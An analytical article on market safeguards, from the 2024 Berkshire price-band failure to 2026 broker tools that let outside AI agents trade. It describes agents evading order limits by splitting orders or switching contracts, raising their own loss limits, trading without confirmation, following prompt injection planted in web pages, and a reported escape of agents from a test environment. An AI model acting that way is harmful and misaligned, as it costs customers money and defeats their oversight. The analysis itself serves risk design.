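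For a simpler example of how this could happen, suppose that a $100 share mistakenly gets a reference price of $10 and bands of $9.50 and $10.50. A bid of $99.95 is now above the upper band, so a broker or venue cancels it or reprices it to $10.50. The same happens to all other bids near $100. The next person who sells without naming a price gets $10.50 or less for a $100 share, which is the kind of trade the bands are meant to prevent.

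CTA and NYSE have not confirmed this account. If it is right, the faulty bands both blocked good orders and allowed bad ones.

### The rebound

Trading in Berkshire's class A shares stopped for nearly two hours. Interactive Brokers' letter to the SEC, *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024* (2024), describes the halt and the reopening. The last reported price stayed at about $185 during the halt, and many retail investors sent market orders, apparently hoping to buy at that price. The shares reopened at $648,000 and rose over the next 98 seconds to $741,971.39, where some investors bought. The price then fell by more than $100,000 within seconds, and the shares closed at $631,110.

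By then CTA had fixed the bands, and the rise took place inside them. Berkshire was a Tier 2 stock with 10% bands, so a reference price of $648,000 would have put the upper band at $712,800. For the shares to trade at $741,971, the reference price must have risen to at least $674,519 in under two minutes. Purchases raised the average used as the reference price, which allowed further purchases at higher prices. Not every other check resumes when a halt ends, either. In a Federal Register filing (2023), the exchange MIAX Pearl said it did not apply its trading collar while a stock reopened.

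NYSE cancelled trades at or below $603,718.30, according to Fortune (2024). That price is exactly 3% below $622,390, and 3% is the usual threshold for a clearly erroneous trade in a stock above $50. The trades at high prices stood, although many were more than 3% above the price before the failure. Under the exchanges' rules, a trade inside the published LULD bands generally does not count as clearly erroneous, so NYSE and the other exchanges said they had no authority to review the high-priced trades.

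Interactive Brokers puts the losses at tens of millions of dollars, shared among traders, brokers that compensated them, and NYSE and its affiliate, which compensated some firms. Interactive Brokers is an interested party because it asked for the trades to be cancelled and was refused. It wants exchanges to regain the power to cancel trades inside the bands in extraordinary cases, and it proposes limiting the bands for such expensive stocks to 5% or $25,000, whichever is less. That limit would have put the first upper band at $673,000. The exchanges made no substantive change to the plan in 2025, and they wrote in their report for that year that they saw no need to recalibrate the bands.

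None of the statements mentions a learned agent, but an agent could easily have made the retail investors' mistake. A policy trained to buy after sharp falls might have sent a market order after the 99.97% drop. If a mask had forbidden market orders, the policy could only have placed a limit order, and a bid of $200 would have gone unfilled when the shares reopened at $648,000.

### Three checks and one price feed

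Defense in depth looks strong if the checks fail independently. If a mask and a broker's collar each miss 1 bad order in 1,000, and their misses are unrelated, then 1 bad order in a million gets past both (0.001 × 0.001).

Suppose that a tenth of each check's misses come from a fault in a shared price feed. That fault defeats both checks 0.0001 of the time. The remaining misses are independent and coincide with a probability of 0.0009², or 0.00000081. Both checks therefore fail together with a probability of about 0.0001008, or roughly 1 in 10,000, which is about a hundred times as often as if all the misses were independent.

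In general, if each of n checks misses a fraction q of bad orders, and a fraction β of those misses comes from a fault that defeats all the checks at once, the joint rate is approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ.

The table applies this to a mask, a broker's collar and a venue's band, each with q = 0.001. All these rates are illustrative, and nobody seems to have published real ones for trading controls.

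| Checks | No shared fault | A tenth of misses shared | A hundredth of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask only | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Mask and collar | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 91,000 |
| Mask, collar and band | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

When a tenth of the misses are shared, adding the exchange's price band to the mask and the collar hardly changes the result. Making the mask and the collar less dependent on the same feed helps far more.

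The averages also understate how serious a shared fault is, because its misses are clustered together rather than spread over the year. CTA's problem lasted 57 minutes, during which an agent making ten decisions a second would make 34,200. If the fault caused all three checks to fail, every bad order in that period would get through.

An agent that trades Berkshire's class A shares might have a mask that allows prices within 5% of the last trade, while its broker's collar and the venue's band each allow 10%. If all three checks read the common data feed, and the feed shows $185, they will all accept an offer to sell at $180 and reject a bid of $622,000, even though the code for each check is working correctly.

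The wrong price also distorts dollar limits on order size. If the mask and the broker both cap an order at $1 million, a price of $185 allows the agent to order 5,405 shares. If it sent a market order for that many during the halt and the whole order filled at the reopening price of $648,000, it would owe about $3.5 billion. The wrong price would not have affected a cap of one share, because a limit in shares doesn't depend on price.

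A second data feed might not have helped. Some shares did trade at about $185, so a feed taken directly from the exchange could have reported the same price. A more independent check would have compared the price with one that the fault could not affect, such as the previous day's close or the price of class B shares, which were not on CTA's list. A class A share converts into 1,500 class B shares, so a class A price of $622,000 corresponds to about $415 per class B share, while a price of $185 corresponds to about 12 cents.

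Other evidence also suggests that the reference price is a weakness. On another morning, according to the SEC, NYSE failed to run opening auctions for 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities, and its staff did not notice until about 10:09. The opening trades normally supply the first reference prices for the LULD bands. Amendment 10, an earlier change to the LULD plan, had improved the choice of first reference price for stocks that don't trade in an opening auction. Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, found that trading pauses became more than 75% less frequent after the amendment took effect.

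The new overnight bands combine two reference prices in the more permissive way. The LULD Plan's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026) explains that the later price is included in case the close has become stale. The bands do not protect against an error in that later price. If a share closes at $100 and an erroneous sale at $50 supplies the other reference, the lower band falls from $80 to $40, while the upper band stays at $120.

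A firm could apply the same two prices more strictly in its mask or gateway by allowing an order only if it is within 20% of both. With references of $100 and $50, the permitted ranges would be $80 to $120 and $40 to $60, which don't overlap, so the agent could not trade at all. That would be useful if one of the prices were wrong. But if the company had just announced terrible news and the share really was worth $50, the agent could not sell until someone at the firm overrode the check.

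## AI agents at retail brokers in 2026

In 2026, several US retail brokers began to let customers connect their brokerage accounts to language models run by other companies, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT. A firm that trains its own trading agent can put a mask inside it, but a broker can't do this with another company's model. The broker can choose which actions to offer the agent, check its orders, and keep its money separate from the customer's other savings, while the AI company and the customer control the rest.

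### Tools in place of a mask

Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a language model operate other software. The broker runs a server with a list of tools, each a named action with set inputs. To trade, the model names a tool and fills in its inputs, such as an account, a symbol, "Buy" and a quantity. The AI client, the app in which the customer runs the model, sends this request to the broker's server.

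A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next pieces of text, so in principle a mask could give zero probability to any quantity above a limit. But only the company running the model could apply that mask, because the broker receives the finished request and can only accept or refuse it.

The broker can still leave out a tool, which has much the same effect as deleting an action from the agent's list. The basic set-up at the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken offers market data and simulated trading but no tool that trades live or moves funds. Users have to add live trading themselves, with an access key that has as few rights as possible. The futures broker NinjaTrader hides tools the account lacks permission to use and offers no tool for withdrawing money.

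Leaving out a tool is a hard limit, but a coarse one. An agent that can place orders can request 1 contract or 100, so order size needs a separate check.

The limit also applies only to agents that use the tools. An agent that logs in with the customer's password can do whatever the customer can do on the broker's website. Pan (2026) reports in *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk* that Schwab's chief executive told analysts in October that the broker was blocking such agents. Schwab plans to offer an MCP connection instead, which could let an outside model look up balances and research but not move money.

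### Robinhood's separate account

Robinhood launched a test version of Agentic Trading on May 27, 2026. The agent trades from a separate account and can use only the money the customer deposits there (Robinhood, 2026). At first it could trade only shares, and Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* specified long positions, which ruled out short selling.

The deposit is the main limit. If a customer deposits $2,000 and the agent buys shares without borrowing, it can't lose more than $2,000. But the deposit does little to limit how often the agent trades. If, for illustration, buying and reselling shares costs 0.1% of their value because buyers pay slightly more than sellers receive, an agent that did this 100 times with its whole balance would lose about 9.5% of the money even if the market never moved. Robinhood's announcement also introduced a credit card for agents with a spending limit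 set by the customer, but it mentioned no limit on the size or number of an agent's trades.

Losses on some products may exceed the deposit. Robinhood planned from the start to add options, futures and cryptocurrency. It warns on its current product page that certain complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment.

Although the account keeps the customer's money separate, a connected agent can read the positions, balances and order history in all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. The agent could use this information to avoid buying more of a stock that the customer already holds in another account. However, data the agent reads leaves Robinhood's systems and falls under the AI company's terms.

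In June, Robinhood listed ten tools for AI agents. One of them, review_equity_order, simulates an order and returns any warnings, while place_equity_order sends an order. Robinhood did not state that an agent had to review an order before placing it.

Robinhood changed its approach to customer approval during the year. At launch, it promised that agents would preview orders "when appropriate". In August, its overview warned that an agent could trade without confirmation if the customer had told it not to ask. Such a preview seems to depend on the model following instructions, so it is closer to a learned tendency than a hard limit.

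Robinhood later added agents that run inside its own app and a feature called Trade Approvals, which lets the customer review each trade before the agent places it. Approvals are on by default, but the product page doesn't specify whether this default covers outside agents connected through MCP. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* allows a user who turns approvals off to have the agent run a trading task as often as once a minute, or up to 390 times in a regular trading day. The agreement contains pre-release terms for employees testing the in-app agent, and the terms for customers may differ.

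If Robinhood's server enforces the approval, the feature is a soft block that only a person can release. That is much safer than instructing the model to check with the customer. But a customer who receives 50 requests a day may start approving them without reading them, much as Citigroup's trader overrode a long list of warnings.

Customers also get a notification each time the agent trades, and can disconnect it with one tap. The notification arrives too late to stop that trade but may help the customer prevent the next one. Under the employee terms, disabling the agent doesn't cancel orders Robinhood has already received, so the customer may have to cancel those separately.

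### NinjaTrader's limits on a connection

A deposit is a weaker safeguard in futures trading, where losses can exceed it. In July 2026, NinjaTrader was testing a connection that let AI agents trade only simulated money. The company announced the public launch on September 9 (NinjaTrader, 2026), and by late September its documentation also listed a live environment. Customers must authorize each environment separately, so an agent approved only for simulated trading cannot use real money.

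NinjaTrader's *Pre-Trade Risk* describes two stages of checks. The server first checks whether the account may trade the product. A risk engine then checks the margin, the order size, the resulting position, and whether the market is open. Both stages treat the account as a whole, so the agent's orders and those the customer places by hand share the same limits.

The customer can also set limits on the agent's connection, which NinjaTrader's *Authentication & Access* describes as optional and off by default. One caps the agent's total exposure, which is the sum of the largest positions that could result in each contract if waiting orders traded. Suppose the account is long three contracts of one kind, with orders waiting to buy two more and to sell one. The worst case is five contracts, because the purchases might trade and the sale might not. If the account is also short one contract of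 another kind, with an order waiting to sell two more, that adds three, for a total of eight. A cap of ten would leave room for two more contracts.

Another cap limits the number of contracts traded in a session. Buying two contracts and then selling them counts as four, and pending orders count too. This restrains the rapid buying and selling that a deposit would otherwise allow. The customer can apply either cap to a single product or contract. Once the customer lists any product, the agent can open positions only in listed products.

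The caps limit the number of contracts, regardless of their value. If one contract covers $300,000 of an asset and another covers $30,000 (hypothetical figures), a cap of five allows a $1.5 million position in the first and a $150,000 position in the second. A customer who trades both would need a separate cap for each.

NinjaTrader always lets the agent close a position, even at its cap, so the agent isn't trapped in a falling market as it would be under a complete pause. But closing can also do harm, because one of the tools closes every position in an account, presumably including any the customer opened by hand. Robinhood avoids this problem by giving the agent a separate account.

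### What a refused agent does next

NinjaTrader's order tool returns one of four results.

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ok | The platform accepted the order, and it is working. |
| blocked | A permission check failed, and the server submitted nothing. |
| rejected | The risk engine or the system that executes orders turned the order down. |
| failed | The exchange or another system rejected the order after the platform accepted it, or the server stopped tracking it after 15 seconds. |

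A "blocked" or "rejected" result includes a reason, which a language model can use to correct its next order. The model's parameters are usually frozen, like those of the policy that sends the same refused order 36,000 times an hour, but the reason becomes part of the model's input. If a cap of ten contracts blocks an order for five, the agent can look up its positions and waiting orders, find that they already use eight, and request two, which is the same correction a projection would make.

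NinjaTrader suggests that a refused agent could resize the order, choose another contract, or stop and ask the customer. Switching contracts may defeat the purpose of the limit. If an agent is refused one stock-index contract, it might buy another on a similar index, and only a cap on total exposure would count both. Splitting a refused order into smaller ones could also get around a limit on order size.

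Giving a reason for a refusal also doesn't ensure that the agent will stop, though the server can refuse the next order too. Nandi and colleagues' agents had many orders refused with a reason each time, but an unknown number of these were first attempts. An agent may retry because the customer told it to keep trying until the order goes through, or because a new conversation doesn't include the earlier refusal. Retrying later can also be correct if the refusal is temporary, such as when the market is closed.

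A very capable agent might look for a way around the server. According to Pan, OpenAI disclosed in July that a group of its agents had broken out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The incident did not involve trading, but it is a reason not to give an agent the broker's password along with its limited tools.

NinjaTrader gives each tool a budget of requests per minute and imposes a short time penalty on an agent that exceeds it, according to NinjaTrader's *Tools*. The documentation doesn't give the numbers. If the budget were 30 orders a minute, an agent could still send 1,800 refused orders an hour, so the budget would protect the server from overload but wouldn't stop the agent from resending refused orders.

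Repeating an order is more dangerous when the server has lost track of the original, because the result is "failed" even though the original may still be working. An agent that orders two contracts, gets this result and orders two more could end up with four. NinjaTrader therefore advises checking the account before resending the order. An exposure cap could limit the damage because it counts waiting orders, but only if the customer has set one.

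An agent can avoid many refusals with estimate_order, a tool that runs the same checks as a real order without creating one. It reports whether the order would pass and the margin and fees it would require. Like a mask, it can keep a forbidden order from being sent, but only if the agent uses it and follows the result. The result can also go out of date if prices move before the agent sends the order.

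The trial can also be too strict. It reports insufficient margin whenever it projects a shortfall, even if the risk engine has not rejected the order. NinjaTrader notes that the real order might still pass, for example if it closes a position. An agent that sent only orders that passed the trial could therefore fail to close a losing position just as its margin ran out.

The agent can't read the limits on its connection in advance. NinjaTrader's *Troubleshooting* says the agent learns of a limit only when a real or trial order would exceed it, from an error that names the limit and the current value. A customer can partly make up for this by stating the limits in the agent's instructions, but would have to remember to update them.

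### An agent that can change its own limits

NinjaTrader lets a connected agent change some of the account's risk settings. The update_risk_settings tool can change the daily and weekly loss limits, the profit limits and the maximum drawdown, which is the largest permitted fall from the account's peak. The agent can use the tool only with the Manage Risk Settings permission, which the customer approves when connecting it.

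NinjaTrader's *Overview* suggests telling the agent to set a $500 daily loss limit that automatically closes the account's positions. The documentation mentions no rule against an agent loosening its limits, so the same tool could later raise the limit to $5,000. If a customer told an agent that had already lost $450 that day to win back the losses, the agent might take the instruction too literally and raise the limit to keep trading.

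The AI client determines whether a person has to approve each change. NinjaTrader marks the tool with a flag that warns the client of a potentially destructive action, and most clients then pause for confirmation. In its *Safety & Disclosures*, NinjaTrader tells customers that an agent may act without confirmation if they have configured the client that way. This description is safer to rely on than the promise on a NinjaTrader marketing page that "every action waits for your approval", because it explains where the approval takes place.

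Customers change the limits on an agent's connection in their account settings, and no tool lets the agent read them. When a connection limit and an account limit both apply, the stricter one is enforced, so the agent cannot loosen its exposure cap by changing the account's limits. However, the connection limits restrict only contracts and volume. An agent limited to five contracts could still lose more on them after raising the account's loss limit. Most customers would do better to set the loss limits themselves and deny the agent permission to change them.

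A customer's changes to an agent's access take effect at different speeds. Revoking the connection stops all of the agent's requests immediately, and a new connection limit applies from the agent's next request. A change to the permissions applies only when the client renews its access token, which lasts about 80 minutes. An agent could therefore keep control over the loss limits for more than an hour after the customer withdraws it.

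Robinhood's June list included no tool for changing risk settings, though Robinhood did not present the list as complete.

### Who controls each part and who bears the losses

Control over an outside agent's trading is divided among the AI company, the customer and the broker.

| Part | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| The model's training and parameters | AI company |
| The choice of model and its instructions | Customer |
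| Confirmation before each order | Customer, through the AI client or any approval setting at the broker |
| The deposit and the limits on the connection | Customer |
| Loss limits on a NinjaTrader account | Customer, and the agent if the customer permits it |
| The list of tools and the checks behind them | Broker |

The customer controls most of the adjustable limits but may not understand them as well as a trading firm's risk manager would. A customer who accepts NinjaTrader's defaults has no limits on the connection and relies on the account's own checks.

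Under both brokers' terms, customers also assume all risk for the orders their agents place. Robinhood says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents, and NinjaTrader says something similar. If a customer tells an agent to sell half of a holding and the agent sells all of it, the trade stands and the customer bears any loss. Robinhood offers to review what the customer asked for and what the agent did, and to help resolve disputes, but it does not promise compensation in its announcement.

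In October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, likewise warned customers who give outside agents access to their bank accounts that "there's a liability transfer", according to Pan.

These terms divide the losses between the broker and the customer, but they do not remove a stockbroker's duties under the Market Access Rule.

### Questions for the regulators

Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, said in October 2026 that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI". According to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*, he added that firms need people who are accountable for the results of their models, and that this will matter more as AI agents become more autonomous. His remarks concerned models firms use in their own business, so they leave open how far a broker must supervise a model its customer chose.

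Seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent 13 questions to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, on June 23 and requested written answers by July 31 (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether a customer's use of an outside AI agent reduces any of the broker's obligations. They also asked whether the SEC has required or recommended safeguards such as funding limits, position limits, order-size limits and trade approvals.

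The Market Access Rule's credit and order-size checks also apply to an agent's stock orders. The rule does not require a separate account for an agent or a customer's approval of each trade, so Robinhood's use of both appears to be its own decision.

The letter also asks about agents that act on false information or on prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page or document to make a model follow someone else's instructions. One of Robinhood's sample requests is for the agent to search news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known stocks. A fraudster who owned such a stock could plant instructions to buy it on a web page. The resulting orders might look normal to the broker, with a reasonable size and a fair price. A list of approved stocks would block purchases of any others, and a small deposit would limit each customer's loss.

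Limits on each account do not control what many accounts do together. The lawmakers ask whether agents trained on similar data could all make the same trades. According to Finder, Robinhood reported that about 200,000 customers had opened agentic accounts and traded more than $1.6 billion, or about $8,000 per customer. If agents for 1% of these customers each bought $5,000 of the same small company's shares after the same news report, the orders would total $10 million. Every order could pass its own account's checks, and only a broker or exchange that added up the orders would see the total.

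*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no published SEC reply as of August 13. This is weak evidence of inaction because, as the blog post notes, agencies often answer such letters late or privately, especially when the signatories belong to the minority party. The post also reports that Atkins said in May that regulated firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy.

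That principle is hard to apply when the AI company supplies the model, the broker supplies the account and the customer connects the two, because any of the three could be said to have deployed the agent. It is somewhat easier to apply to Robinhood's in-app agents. Another company still makes the model, but Robinhood offers it to customers and runs the tools around it, so Robinhood would find it harder to argue that only the customer had deployed the agent.
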